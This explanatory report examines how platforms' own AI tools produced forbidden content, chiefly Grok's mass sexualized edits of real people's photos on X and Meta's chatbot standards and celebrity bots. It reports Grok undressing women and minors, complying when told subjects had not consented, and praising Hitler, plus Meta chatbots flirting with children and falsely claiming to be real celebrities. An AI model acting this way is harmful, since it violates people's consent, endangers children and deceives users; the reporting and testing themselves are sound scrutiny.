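# When a platform's own AI produces content the platform forbids its users to post

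## What does it mean for a platform's own AI to break the platform's rules?

Many social media platforms now offer their own generative AI tools, such as chatbots, image editors and writing assistants. A first-party AI feature is a tool that the platform's own company, or a sister company, supplies inside the platform, such as Grok on X or Meta AI on Instagram. Some of these features have produced material that the same companies forbid their users to post. In the best-known case, in December 2025 and January 2026, Grok edited photographs of real people into sexualized images on X.

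One exchange went roughly like this. A woman posts an ordinary photograph of herself, and a stranger replies, tagging Grok's account and asking for the same picture with her in a bikini. According to Insurance Journal's *Chatbot Grok Makes Sexual Images of Kids as Users Test AI Guardrails* (2026), whatever Grok generates in answer to a tag appears as a post on the network, so the altered picture appears in the thread under Grok's name. The woman gets a notification of the post and, as Lawfare pointed out, another for every further response. X forbids its users to post sexualized pictures of real people without their consent, but the account that posted this one belongs to the company.

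### One company in three roles

That picture involves three roles. A developer trains the AI model, a deployer offers it to the public, and a host stores and shows the resulting posts. These can be separate firms, and for fake sexual images they usually were. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026) describes the older process in four steps: someone found a capable tool (typically a dedicated app or website), uploaded a photograph of the target, generated the fake in private, and then distributed it somewhere else. Each step took some effort, and there was a gap between making the image and spreading it. On X the steps have merged into one public act. The photograph is often on the platform already, and the tool works inside the thread, so generating the image also posts it.

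For Grok, one corporate group holds all three roles. Duong (2026), in *X focuses its automated enforcement on child protection in the UK*, describes Grok as a service that xAI, X's parent company, runs and has fully integrated into X. (The names have shifted since. xAI merged with SpaceX early in 2026 and became SpaceXAI in July, as Moon (2026), in *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI*, reported. In October came the announcement of yet another name, SpaceXSI, which Chu (2026), in *Elon Musk rebrands SpaceXAI following Trump directive*, covered and which the company's current contracts carry.)

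Combining the roles in one company removes a check on the toolmaker. A host with no ties to the toolmaker can shut it out, as Reddit did when it banned links to apps that make nude images of real people, along with the images themselves. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (Gao, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026), a study of 40 social media platforms, quotes this example. A company in all three roles would have to act against its own product.

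The company behind a first-party feature also receives the source photograph and the instruction before any altered image exists, so it can decline to make one. An ordinary host lacks this opportunity because it normally first sees an image as a finished upload of unknown origin.

### Two rule books for users

Platform rules set out what people may not post, and the company enforces them by removing posts and suspending accounts. On its general rules page, X phrases most of its rules as "You may not", including the ban on non-consensual nudity. An acceptable use policy is a separate set of contract terms on what people may not do with an AI tool. In the version that took effect in January 2025, xAI (2025) barred users from depicting people's likenesses "in a pornographic manner" and from sexualizing children. The August 2026 version, from SpaceXSI (2026), adds an explicit ban on "undressing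 or nudifying real persons". That version applies to "anyone using our Service", and the penalty for breaking it is action against the user's account.

X has widened its own rule in the same direction. X's *Non-consensual nudity policy* (2021) prohibited posting or sharing intimate pictures that someone had produced or distributed without consent. X's *Private Content* (2024) still concerned sharing, but it expressly covered digital manipulation that puts a person's face on a nude body. X's *Non-consensual nudity policy* (2026), dated August, also bans users from creating or manipulating content that sexualizes an identifiable adult without explicit consent, and prompting an AI for it is a violation even if the attempt fails. The page makes no similar commitment about what Grok will or won't make. X does warn that it may suspend any account it identifies as the "original poster" of such media,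 and in the bikini example that poster is Grok.

The contracts behind the rule books also place responsibility on the user. SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service* (2026) group a user's prompt and Grok's answer together as "User Content", for which the user is responsible. An indemnity clause also requires users to cover the company's losses from their use of Grok. These terms exclude Grok on X, which is covered by X's own terms, but those work much the same way. Under the clause in force since January 15, 2026, users are responsible for their content, "including any inputs, prompts, outputs", according to *User Responsibility for Posted Content* (2026), a record from the contract-monitoring service ConductAtlas. CryptoSlate's *X claims the right to share your private AI chats with everyone* identified that wording as a core revision to the November 2024 terms.

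None of this is unique to Elon Musk's companies. Gao and colleagues collected platforms' policies between April and June 2025 and found that 17 of the 40 platforms offered their own AI tools. Ten had rules on how users may publish what those tools produce. Pinterest, for example, makes the business user "solely responsible" for judging whether an output is fit to publish. The researchers conclude that rules on AI-generated posts hold the people who create and distribute them accountable. They also argue that platforms see themselves as "co-producers" of what their own tools make, because 14 of the 17 describe safeguards on those tools, such as output controls, labels and watermarks. But a company can filter its tool's output and still disclaim all responsibility for it in the contract, a kind of disclaimer that Pinterest's clause illustrates.

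Strictly speaking, Grok cannot break either set of rules, because it is not a user and has agreed to nothing. Insurance Journal's report described the images of minors in minimal clothing as an "apparent violation" of Grok's own acceptable use policy, but that policy binds the person who typed the request. When people say a platform's AI broke the platform's rules, they mean more loosely that the company's system produced, and sometimes published, material that the company would remove and would punish a user for uploading.

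### Four ways forbidden output arises

In January 2026, Common Sense Media (2026), a US nonprofit that reviews technology for families, tested Grok on its mobile app, its website and its public account on X. Where the output appears greatly affects who can plausibly count as its maker and its publisher.

The AI may post in public from a company account, as in the opening example. The stranger chose the target and the change, the company's system made the image, and the company's account published it. Insurance Journal reported that Grok "created and published" such pictures, but X's contract makes the person who asked responsible for the output. Both descriptions fit the same events, and much of the argument over liability is about which one a court should adopt.

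In another case, a user makes an image with the company's AI and then posts it, for example by generating it in the Grok app, saving it and uploading it from a personal account. Platform rules apply easily here because a person has shared something forbidden. UK law also covers this case, at least as Ofcom, the communications regulator, reads it. The law firm DLA Piper (2024) summarized Ofcom's position as treating AI content that users share exactly like content that humans made. The company can still intervene when the image is generated and again when it is posted. Gao and colleagues found two platforms, LinkedIn and TikTok, that claim to run an additional safety check when users share content.

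The output may also stay in a private chat, where nobody has published it in the ordinary sense. A rule against posting doesn't cover that output, so X's new wording on prompting and generating matters. Other people also can't report an image that only the requester has seen. Meta's *Adult Sexual Exploitation* policy is an example of the older type of rule. It covers AI-generated imagery, but the acts it forbids are sharing, threatening to share, offering and asking for it. UK regulation has a similar boundary. Ofcom (2026) explained in February that images a chatbot creates without searching the internet are generally in scope only if they are pornographic or if users can share them with other users of the chatbot.

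Finally, the company itself may publish an AI character or a template. A character is a chatbot with a ready-made name, picture and manner. A template is a preset effect that users apply to their own material. The company made and published the design, but each conversation or image still needs a user to start it. Some features don't need a user to start them. Gao and colleagues mention Quora's AI-generated answers to selected questions and YouTube's AI summaries of videos. It is hard to name anyone but the company as the maker or publisher of these, whatever material the system drew on.

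Which law applies to a chatbot character can depend on who built it. According to DLA Piper, Ofcom counts the output of a user-created chatbot as user-generated content. In an open letter to online services, Fussell, then Ofcom's interim head of online safety, defined that term as content "generated, uploaded or shared by the user" that other users can encounter. Output from a character the company built fits that definition much less easily, even if the character behaves exactly like one a user built.

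### Rule breaches, illegal acts and safety failures

A company's rules can forbid what the law allows. An edited picture of an adult in a bikini breaks X's current rule if it sexualizes an identifiable person who hasn't consented, but it may be lawful in the United States. FIRE, a free-speech advocacy group, notes that the First Amendment generally protects nudity and sexual content involving adults unless it falls into a narrow unprotected category, and argues that the use of AI doesn't change the analysis. Congress has criminalized some of this material through the Take It Down Act, which, as Gao and colleagues note, penalizes individuals who publish non-consensual deepfakes online. Plenty of degrading material falls outside that offense, and the company's own rule may be the only one that applies to it.

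The law can also forbid acts that a company's rules don't cover. In the UK it is a crime to share an intimate image of someone without consent, including an AI-made image, and since February 6, 2026 it has also been unlawful to create or request one. Possessing an intimate or sexual image of a child is illegal there whether or not it is a photograph. If an adult in Britain generates an intimate image of a colleague without consent and keeps it, that person has acted unlawfully but has broken no platform rule under the standard X published in March 2024, which stresses sharing. So even if Grok produced forbidden images, whether anyone broke the law depends on the image, the act and the country.

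Some failures break neither kind of rule. In 2025 Reuters reported on an internal Meta document, "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", that set out what the company's chatbots could produce. According to PC Gamer, it allowed them to fabricate information as long as they added a disclaimer. A chatbot that made up a medical fact under such a disclaimer would have complied with the standards and, in most circumstances, with the law, but a reader who believed it could still be harmed.

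That document also complicates the idea of "the company's rules". Unlike the public documents, it is a rule book for the AI, and users had not seen it before a journalist did. It permitted romantic and sensual conversations with children. In a statement to Reuters that Global News carried, Meta's spokesman said the examples in question were "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies". If so, a chatbot could follow its written internal standard and contradict company policy in the same sentence. Meta's public *Policies* page applies the Community Standards "to everyone" and to all content, "including AI-generated content".

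### Immunity, removal and risk assessment

Section 230 in the United States and the hosting exemption in the EU shield hosts from much of the liability for what other people post. Both protections depend on the content coming from someone other than the host. In the opening example, the host's own software produced the content on a stranger's instructions.

Under notice and removal, a platform must act on an item only after someone reports it. X's help page *US Take It Down Act* explains how to report intimate images by opening a menu on the post and completing a form. X says it will remove the images if the report is valid. This procedure applies only after an image has been posted, and it does not change the tool that made the image.

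A risk assessment duty applies earlier and requires the company to study and reduce the dangers of its own service, regardless of who or what created a given image. Ofcom opened its investigation into X on January 12, 2026, in part to examine whether the company had done enough to assess and mitigate the risk of sexual deepfakes spreading on the platform. The EU's Digital Services Act imposes a comparable duty on very large platforms, called systemic risk assessment.

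## What happened when Grok undressed people on X?

### From photo editor to flood

Users could generate sexual images with Grok months before the episode that made it notorious. According to *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), a policy brief from the European NGO AI Forensics, xAI introduced a "Spicy Mode" in August 2025 that let people generate adult content, including full nudity, on Grok's own website. On X, people were also tagging Grok's account and asking it to undress someone in a photograph, and those requests multiplied through December.

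Around Christmas, X added an "Edit Image" icon that appeared when a user hovered over a picture on the site. The user could type any change into a text box and get the result in seconds. Musk advertised the tool on December 25 with a video in which someone adds two children to a photograph of a couple. PetaPixel's *X Users Have the Power to Edit Any Image Without Permission* (2025) reported that X switched the feature on by default, offered no way to opt out and did not notify people when someone edited their pictures. Many of the early complaints came from artists worried about their work, but one user warned on December 24 that the tool put everyone on the site at risk because it worked on any family photo, past or present.

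On December 31, Musk shared a Grok-made picture of himself in a bikini and another of a SpaceX rocket with a woman's undressed body superimposed on it. In the nine days before those posts, Grok's account published 311,762 images. In the nine days from December 31 to January 8, it published more than 4.4 million, about fourteen times as many. These figures come from *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026), a New York Times investigation that traces the surge in interest to Musk's posts. The timing fits that explanation, but the posts also came a week after the button launched, when requests were already growing.

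Many of the targets had no part in the exchange. For *Grok Unleashed*, AI Forensics' first report on the episode, Bouchaud (2026) collected 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok's account between December 25 and January 1. About 95% were replies, nearly all of them under someone else's post. These figures cover all mentions, including ordinary questions. At least a quarter asked for an image. AI Forensics' later brief describes all 50,000 as image requests, which overstates the original finding. Conger and colleagues found that some of the women in the altered pictures were influencers, musicians or actresses, while others appeared to be everyday users. On January 5, one woman wrote "Immediately delete this" about a picture of herself.

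The first official complaints came on January 2. The French government accused Grok of generating "clearly illegal" sexual content without people's consent and flagged a possible breach of EU law, according to Bloomberg Law's *Grok Sexual Images Draw Rebuke, France Flags Content as Illegal* (2026). The same day, India's IT ministry gave X a 72-hour ultimatum over "obscene" output, according to a report by the news site Rest of World quoted in Pixel Envy's *Grok Is Being Used to Depict Horrific Violence Against Real Women*. Formal investigations followed in several countries.

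### The rules at the time

X's March 2024 rule against sharing "sexual, nude, or intimate media" without permission listed four examples: hidden-camera footage, secretly taken pictures of someone's body, images that put one person's face on another's nude body, and images from an intimate setting that were never meant for the public.

The typical Grok edit did not match any of these neatly. It kept the woman in the photograph and changed her clothes to a bikini, so there was no second body and often no nudity. The word "sexual" could still cover the result, but only if a moderator decided that a bikini picture was sexual. Another clause barred users from sharing pictures of private individuals without their permission, but exempted media that was already publicly available. The source photographs were often public posts, and the text did not specify whether the exemption covered altered copies.

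The AI company's contract had similar gaps. The ban on pornographic depictions in xAI's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2025) covered explicit images but probably not swimwear. The policy also banned violating a person's privacy or "right to publicity", meaning their control over the use of their likeness. That clause appears in a list of illegal activities, so it seems to depend on what the law already forbids, though its wording alone sounds broad enough to cover almost any unwanted edit.

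The policy's ban on sexualizing children was much clearer, because it was unqualified. In a sample of 20,000 images Grok had published, Bouchaud found 30 that showed girls or young women, some of them very young, in minimal clothing. X's August 2026 rule settles much of the doubt about adults, since it expressly covers "sexually suggestive" content.

### The first answers from Musk and X

Harrison Dupré (2026) recalled in *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations* that Musk at first laughed at the nudified images and praised the growth in X's user numbers. On January 6, X's head of product, Nikita Bier, announced that four days of heavy traffic had produced the highest engagement in the company's history, without mentioning the images. Musk also defended users' right to generate whatever they liked within the law, according to Social Media Today.

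The closest thing to an admission of fault came from Grok's own account, which posted, "We've identified lapses in safeguards and are urgently fixing them." *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* (Fatimah, 2026) reported the statement on January 3. Another post expressed regret for a sexualized image, generated on December 28, of two girls estimated to be 12 to 16 years old. A chatbot's output is poor evidence of what its maker knows or intends, though many outlets treated these posts as confessions. Ars Technica's *xAI silent after Grok sexualized images of kids; dril mocks Grok's "apology"* (2026) pointed out that Grok wrote the apology because a user asked for one, and that xAI itself had said nothing for days.

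X's safety team issued the first official response on Saturday, January 3, describing how X removes illegal content and suspends accounts. The same day, Musk wrote that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. The team's response contained no apology for how Grok worked, and Ars Technica's *X blames users for Grok-generated CSAM; no fixes announced* (2026) found no planned fix in it. Both messages dealt only with illegal content, though much of what Grok was posting might have been lawful.

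### Two restrictions in one week

X first cut off free users' access to Grok's image generation on the platform, on January 8 according to Conger and colleagues, or January 9 in most other accounts. Grok's account announced that "image generation and editing are currently limited to paying subscribers," as Nolan (2026) reported for Fortune. The separate Grok app still generated pictures without a subscription, according to Bloomberg Law's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026). After the change, non-subscribers could still edit images and digitally undress people, according to The Star's *Elon Musk's Grok generated 3 million sexualised images in just 11 days* (2026).

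AI Forensics found that verified users requested 22% of the images from Grok's public account before the change and practically all of them afterward. The limit shut out the users who had requested the other 78%, and total output fell sharply. But subscribers could still request the same edits. Virginia's attorney general later argued in a lawsuit that the restriction "simply made that generation profitable", as AsiaOne's *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualised images* (2026) reported.

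On January 14, two days after Malaysia and Indonesia blocked Grok, X said it had taken technical measures to stop "the Grok account" from editing images of real people "in revealing clothing such as bikinis", even for paying subscribers. Bloomberg Law's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026) reported this as an end to making such images with Grok altogether, but the announcement covered only the account on X. Conger and colleagues found a week later that Grok's app and website still let people generate sexual content in private.

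AI Forensics found that on X, the share of Grok's images showing people in minimal attire dropped from about half around New Year to below 10% on January 13 and 14. Part of that measurement predates the announcement, so X may have tightened the system before saying so, or paying users may have asked for different things. According to Conger and colleagues, Grok largely ignored requests for bikinis after the block but still dressed women in leotards and one-piece bathing suits.

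### Counting the images

Several groups tried to measure how many such images Grok produced. Their results differ by very large factors, mostly because they used different parts of Grok's output and different definitions. All of them counted only what Grok's account posted publicly on X, so the figures exclude images that people made privately on the app or the website.

One widely quoted number came from deepfake researcher Genevieve Oh, who analyzed the images that Grok's account posted over 24 hours in the week of January 5. Oh found about 6,700 an hour that were sexually suggestive or "nudifying", or about 160,000 in a day, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk's Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026). Oh also calculated that sexualized images made up 85% of Grok's output, TechSpot reported. If both figures describe the same day, Grok was posting roughly 7,900 images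 of all kinds an hour. The New York Times' total for the nine-day surge averages more than 20,000 an hour. Either Oh picked a slow day, or the analysis missed some of the images and the true hourly number of sexualized ones was higher.

Copyleaks, a company that detects AI content, gave an even lower estimate. It found "roughly one nonconsensual sexualized image per minute" in the stream it observed on December 31, Indicator reported, and called the estimate conservative.

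Bouchaud's percentages came from 20,000 images that Grok generated for about 8,500 users between December 25 and January 1. One of Google's Gemini models examined each image and recorded whether it showed a person, how old that person looked and whether they wore "minimal attire" such as underwear or a bikini. Some 53% of the images showed someone in minimal attire, and 81% of those people presented as women. A manual check of 100 images gave the same proportions. A 2% figure that news reports often apply to the sexual images covers all the images of people who appeared to be 18 or younger, about 400 in total, whatever they were wearing. The 30 images of girls and young women in minimal attire came from a manual check of that group. Most of the sample predates the surge, and Bouchaud warns against generalizing from it.

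The best-known estimate, from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that researches online hate and disinformation, is that Grok posted about 3 million sexualized images. The Center drew a random sample of 20,000 from the roughly 4.6 million images that Grok posted between December 29 and January 8. (Some accounts give January 9 as the end date, but the Center's rate of 190 sexualized images a minute, also given in Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*, matches eleven full days.) It counted an image as sexualized if it showed a person in a sexual position, in revealing clothing such as underwear or swimwear, or covered in fluid meant to look sexual. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reported that the Center, with the help of AI, put 12,995 of the sampled images in this category. The Center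 identified 101 sexualized images that appeared to show children.

The Center's results imply a total of about 4.62 million images, so each image in the sample represents about 231 on X. At that ratio, the 12,995 sexualized images in the sample represent about 3.0 million on X, and the 101 that appear to show children represent a little over 23,000.

Chance affects the estimate for children much more than the total of 3 million. In a random sample of 20,000, a share of 65% is accurate to within about 0.7 percentage points at the 95% confidence level, or some 30,000 images either way in the total. The estimate for children is based on only 101 images, and another sample of the same size might well have contained 85 or 120. Its range at the same confidence level is roughly 19,000 to 28,000 images.

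Classification mistakes are harder to deal with, because a bigger sample doesn't remove them. If the Center's method had wrongly marked just 20 adults as children, the estimate would be about 4,600 too high, and missing 20 children would have made it too low by the same amount. Apparent age is hard to judge from a photograph, and these photographs were also synthetic.

Conger and colleagues made a separate estimate, starting from a total of 4.4 million images supplied by Tweet Binder, an analytics company that collects posts on X. They ran two AI models on 525,000 images from January 1 to 7, one to find women and the other to judge whether a picture was sexual, and checked a selection by hand. At least 41% were sexual images of women, which gives 1.8 million of the 4.4 million. This is lower than the Center's figure partly by design, since it leaves out men, covers two fewer days and errs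 on the side of caution. The estimate also assumes that December 31 and January 8, which the sample did not cover, were similar to the days in between.

The two estimates are consistent on overall volume. The Center's total is only about 200,000 higher, and it covers two extra days at the end of December, when Grok was posting far less. Both estimates also put the number of sexualized images Grok published in the millions. For comparison, Conger and colleagues cite Mr. Deepfakes, once among the largest forums for fake sexual material, which hosted 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023. The comparison is loose because a video takes more work than a still picture, but Grok's output was far larger.

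### Sexualized, non-consensual and illegal

The Center's figure was for 3 million sexualized images, and it had not measured how many were non-consensual or explicit. A day after publication, OECD's *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026), an AI-written summary on its incident monitor, described all 3 million as "non-consensual". IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* later called them "explicit".

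A person or a program can determine whether an image is sexualized from the picture alone. Musk's picture of himself in a bikini would count as sexualized under the Center's definition, which includes images of people in revealing swimwear.

Whether an image is non-consensual depends on whether the person in it is real and whether they agreed, which can't be determined from the image alone. Musk evidently agreed to the bikini picture, and so does anyone who asks Grok to alter a photograph of themselves. An invented person can't give or refuse consent. An edit can also be non-consensual without being sexual in the ordinary sense, and AI Forensics gives the example of removing a Muslim woman's hijab. The reporting leaves no doubt that a great many of Grok's images were non-consensual, since users openly asked for changes to strangers' photographs, but neither of the two large estimates measured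 what share were.

Whether the material is illegal depends on the country and the act as well as the image, and neither of the two large estimates assessed legality. Bouchaud's report states that it offers no legal assessment. California's attorney general sent xAI a cease-and-desist letter on January 16. His office's announcement, *Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI* (2026), said that creating or distributing child sexual abuse material (CSAM) is a crime. The letter was a demand from a law enforcement official, and no court had ruled on the images.

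Consent is irrelevant when the images show children. But the estimate of 23,000 is not a count of crimes, because the Center's definition includes images of children in swimwear and legal definitions of CSAM vary.

The company has used all of these categories at different times. Its January 3 warning was about illegal content, its January 14 block was about revealing clothing, and a November 2026 statement described protections against "explicit images of minors or real people". A filter could meet the November description and still allow the bikini edits that started the scandal.

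### Tests after the block

Reuters ran the most systematic test of whether Grok had changed. Nine of its reporters, six men and three women in the US and the UK, gave Grok fully clothed photographs of themselves and each other and asked for sexualized or humiliating versions. They used fictional scenarios in which they told Grok that the person pictured had not consented. In the first round, from January 14 to 16, Grok produced the images in 45 of 55 attempts (82%), according to The Independent's *Grok generates sexualised images even when told subjects don't consent*. In 31 of those 45 cases, the reporters had warned that the person was especially vulnerable, and in 17 they had said that the images would be used to degrade that person.

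A second round on January 27 and 28 produced images in 29 of 43 attempts (67%). Reuters could not tell whether the company had changed anything between the rounds. With so few attempts, chance alone would produce a gap of that size about one time in ten. Across both rounds 24 attempts failed, but Grok called the request inappropriate in only seven of them. At other times it gave no answer, returned a generic error, or produced a picture of a different, apparently AI-generated person.

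The reporters used their own and each other's photographs, so the test had no real victims. They tested whether Grok would refuse when told that the person pictured had not consented, and it usually did not. They asked for no full nudity or explicit sex acts, so the percentages don't measure how Grok responds to such requests. Reuters also tried the same or nearly the same requests on ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama, and all three declined every time. xAI did not answer detailed questions about the findings and repeatedly replied, "Legacy Media Lies."

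These results don't contradict the drop that AI Forensics measured. The Independent reported that Grok's public account was no longer producing sexualized images on the same scale. The remaining problem was mostly in output the public could not see. AI Forensics analyzed about 2,000 user conversations with Grok in January and found that the overwhelming majority of the content showed nudity or sexual activity. It reported suspected images of minors to French regulators. A reporter for The Verge also got Grok to remove clothing from photographs of himself for free on the app, the website and the chatbot page inside X, according to Engadget's *Grok, which maybe stopped undressing women without their consent, still undresses men*. Engadget suggested that the new safeguards might protect only women, but one man's photographs are too little evidence to conclude that.

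X then brought Grok's editing back in the box where users write their posts. Engadget's *X has a slightly more functional photo editor now* reported that X launched a photo editor there on April 7, 2026, with an option to "edit with words, powered by Grok". A picture edited there is posted under the user's name, whereas the replies in January were posted under Grok's.

In June WIRED reviewed hundreds of public links to material that users had already made with Grok and found dozens of sexualized images, according to Social Media Today. These included deepfakes of famous women, and xAI removed the links afterward, IBTimes UK reported. Public links are only a selection of what people made and don't include the requests Grok refused, so the review can't provide a failure rate like Reuters'. It does show that such images were still online five months after the block. IBTimes UK also reported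 that Google's competing model, Gemini, rejected one request about a celebrity but fulfilled another.

Virginia and Oregon sued several of Musk's companies on November 23, 2026. Virginia alleges that X's statements about the January changes were "false, deceptive or misleading", because users could still make non-consensual sexualized images through the separate app and website. No court has ruled on that claim. Harrison Dupré reported the company's reply that it had "acted promptly" when people found ways to misuse Grok Imagine, its image generator, and that those people had worked "aggressively to circumvent our safeguards".

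AI Forensics described the earlier images on X differently, saying that users had needed only simple, direct requests and had no safeguards to get around. The company's statement was about Grok Imagine and explicit images, so both accounts could be accurate. The word "promptly" is harder to defend for X, where 17 days passed between the image of the two girls and the block on January 14.

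## Has it happened on other platforms and with other kinds of content?

Meta has had failures comparable to Grok's undressing of people in images on X. They occurred on Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, and many were in text. Grok had also posted praise of Hitler on X half a year before the undressing incident.

### Meta's standards for its chatbots

In August 2025, Reuters revealed "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", an internal Meta document of more than 200 pages that covered Meta AI, the company's general assistant, and the other chatbots on its apps. Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including its chief ethicist, had approved it, according to Global News' *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*. Staff and contractors were supposed to follow it when they built and trained the products. It included a caveat that the outputs it allowed were not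 necessarily "ideal or even preferable".

The standards allowed a chatbot to have romantic conversations with children and comment on a child's attractiveness, but not to describe a child under 13 as sexually desirable. Meta spokesman Andy Stone called the passages permitting this behavior erroneous and said the company had separate policies for its AI characters that prohibited sexualizing children. He acknowledged that Meta had enforced those policies inconsistently.

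The bad examples were probably not an oversight, although a few could have slipped past the reviewers of such a long document. They came with sample sentences and an age limit, and Meta's staff set careful limits in other parts of the standards. The chatbots had to refuse to make a picture of Taylor Swift naked, but if a user asked for her topless, they could respond with a picture of her holding an enormous fish. They could show adults being punched or kicked, but not death or gore.

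The clearest conflict with a rule for users concerns race. Meta's *Hateful Conduct* policy bars users of Facebook, Instagram and Threads from directly attacking people on the basis of race and other protected characteristics. The internal standards also banned hate speech, but an exception let the AI "create statements that demean people on the basis of their protected characteristics". The outputs listed as acceptable included a paragraph arguing that Black people are less intelligent than white people.

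This exception applied whatever the person's reason for asking, though one possible defense is that someone might want the paragraph in order to rebut it. A text that one person requests in a private chat is also not obviously an attack on anybody, but the same paragraph would look very much like one if a user posted it on Facebook. Meta had no comment on the example when Reuters raised it. Evelyn Douek, a Stanford law professor who studies how technology companies regulate speech, was puzzled that the company would allow it. She said the law was unsettled, but that producing troubling material is different from letting a user post it: "morally, ethically and technically, it's clearly a different question".

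After Reuters asked about the document, Meta removed the passages that allowed chatbots to flirt and engage in romantic role play with children. Stone said the company had not revised the other passages Reuters had flagged. Meta declined to share the new version, so outsiders could not verify the change and had no indication that Meta had removed the exception for demeaning statements.

US Senator Hawley (2025), in *Hawley Letter to Meta re AI Chatbots Engaging Romantically with Kids*, demanded every draft and final version of the standards by September 19, along with the company's enforcement playbooks and a list of the products the standards covered. Senator Markey (2025) urged Meta to keep minors off its chatbots entirely and reminded the company that it had disregarded the same request two years before.

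### The celebrity chatbots

Later that August, Reuters reported that Meta's apps carried dozens of flirtatious chatbots that used the names and faces of celebrities without their permission, including Swift, Scarlett Johansson and Anne Hathaway. Meta's rules prohibited "direct impersonation" and nude, intimate or sexually suggestive AI images of public figures. Over several weeks of testing by Reuters, the chatbots often insisted that they were the real people and routinely made sexual advances. According to KSL's *Meta created flirty chatbots of Taylor Swift, other celebrities without permission*, the chatbots of adult celebrities produced realistic intimate pictures when testers asked for them. Users could also make public chatbots of child celebrities.

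Users built many of these characters with Meta's tool, but a product leader in Meta's generative AI division made at least three of them, including two of Swift. Stone described that employee's chatbots as product testing. They were open to the public, though, and their counters recorded more than 10 million interactions with the employee's characters in total.

Stone said Meta's tools should not have made the intimate images of adults or any images of child celebrities, and he blamed the lingerie pictures on failures to enforce company policy. He said the characters themselves were acceptable as long as Meta had labeled them as parodies, but Reuters found that some had no label. A parody label is also hard to reconcile with a chatbot that insists it is the actual singer and invites a stranger to her house. Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, who heads the performers' union SAG-AFTRA, warned that users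 who fall in love with a chatbot that looks and talks like a star could put the real person in danger, because stalkers are already a serious threat to famous people.

Meta took down the employee's chatbots shortly after Reuters began testing them. It deleted about a dozen of the celebrity chatbots, both labeled and unlabeled, just before Reuters published its report, and Stone declined to explain why. Deleting labeled chatbots conflicts with his position that the label made them acceptable.

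### Teenagers' access and the New Mexico case

In October 2025, Meta announced plans to introduce parental controls for its AI characters in early 2026. Parents would be able to block particular characters or turn off one-on-one chats with all of them. They would also get a general idea of what their children were discussing, but would not see the full conversations. They would not be able to turn off the Meta AI assistant, Fortune (2025) reported.

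On January 23, 2026, Meta went further, saying it would suspend teenagers' access to its existing AI characters worldwide while it built a new version with parental controls, according to Reuters' *Meta halts teens' access to AI characters globally* (2026). The suspension also covered people who claimed to be adults but whom Meta's age-prediction software judged to be teenagers. The assistant again stayed available, according to Engadget's *Meta is temporarily pulling teens' access from its AI chatbot characters*. The August 2025 standards had applied to both the assistant and the characters, so the suspension removed only part of what they covered.

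Three days later, a New Mexico court released internal Meta messages. The state's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, had sued the company for failing to protect children on Facebook and Instagram. According to Reuters' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026), his filing alleged that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had approved minors' access to chatbot companions that safety staff had warned were capable of sexual interactions.

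Some of the messages dealt with the reverse case, where adults conduct romantic role play with AI characters that represent minors. In January 2024, Meta's head of child safety policy, Ravi Sinha, wrote that creating or marketing such characters was "not advisable or defensible". Storyboard18, which quoted the message, also reported that Meta's global head of safety, Antigone Davis, supported stopping adults from creating them. So senior safety staff had objected to at least one form of sexualized chatbot about 19 months before Reuters published the standards.

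The evidence about Zuckerberg is less direct because he wrote none of the disclosed messages. His views appear in them only through employees' accounts, such as a February 2024 summary that described him as wanting fewer restrictions on AI companions. Engadget's *Mark Zuckerberg was initially opposed to parental controls for AI chatbots* reported that, according to the filing, he opposed "explicit" conversations with minors but also rejected parental controls. IBTimes UK's *Zuckerberg Overruled His Own Safety Experts to Keep 'Romantic' AI Chatbots Online* reported that Stone denied the state's claims.

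The case went to trial in February. New Mexico Courts' *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026) describes a first phase before a jury, on unfair practices, and a second before a judge alone, on whether Meta had created a public nuisance. The jury found 75,000 violations of the state's Unfair Practices Act and imposed the maximum of $5,000 for each, a total of $375 million, according to PPC Land (2026). On August 6 the judge, Bryan Biedscheid, ordered changes to the platforms, including restrictions on AI chatbots and a limit of 90 hours a month for users under 18. The order protects only children in New Mexico and sets Meta no deadline, Education Week (2026) reported, and the company has said it will appeal.

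Both decisions were about Facebook and Instagram in general, so the $375 million is not a penalty for the chatbot standards. Later in August, Meta reached a settlement with 52 attorneys general, worth about $17 billion according to PBS. That was not a penalty for the standards either, because the claims were about addictive design and harm to children. On the day of the settlement, Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, said that AI chatbots "pose a comparable concern". Whitford and Miller (2026), in *AI chatbots offer next front for US state AGs following Meta settlement*, took this as a sign of more pressure to come on the companies that develop chatbots.

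### Grok's antisemitic posts in July 2025

X forbids users to attack others on the basis of race, ethnicity or religious affiliation, among other things. The rule was in place long before Grok's posts of July 8, 2025.

That day, an account named Cindy Steinberg, which Rolling Stone described as a troll, called children who died in a flood at a Christian summer camp in Texas "future fascists". Grok's account responded with posts claiming that people with surnames like Steinberg kept turning up in anti-white activism. When a user asked which historical figure would deal with the problem best, Grok named Hitler. Another user asked why Hitler would be effective, and Grok endorsed rounding people up and sending them to camps. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, collected these posts from screenshots because X had deleted the originals. Grok also called itself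 "MechaHitler".

A user who wrote these things would clearly have broken the rule on hateful conduct. The bikini edits were harder to judge because it was less clear what counted as sexual.

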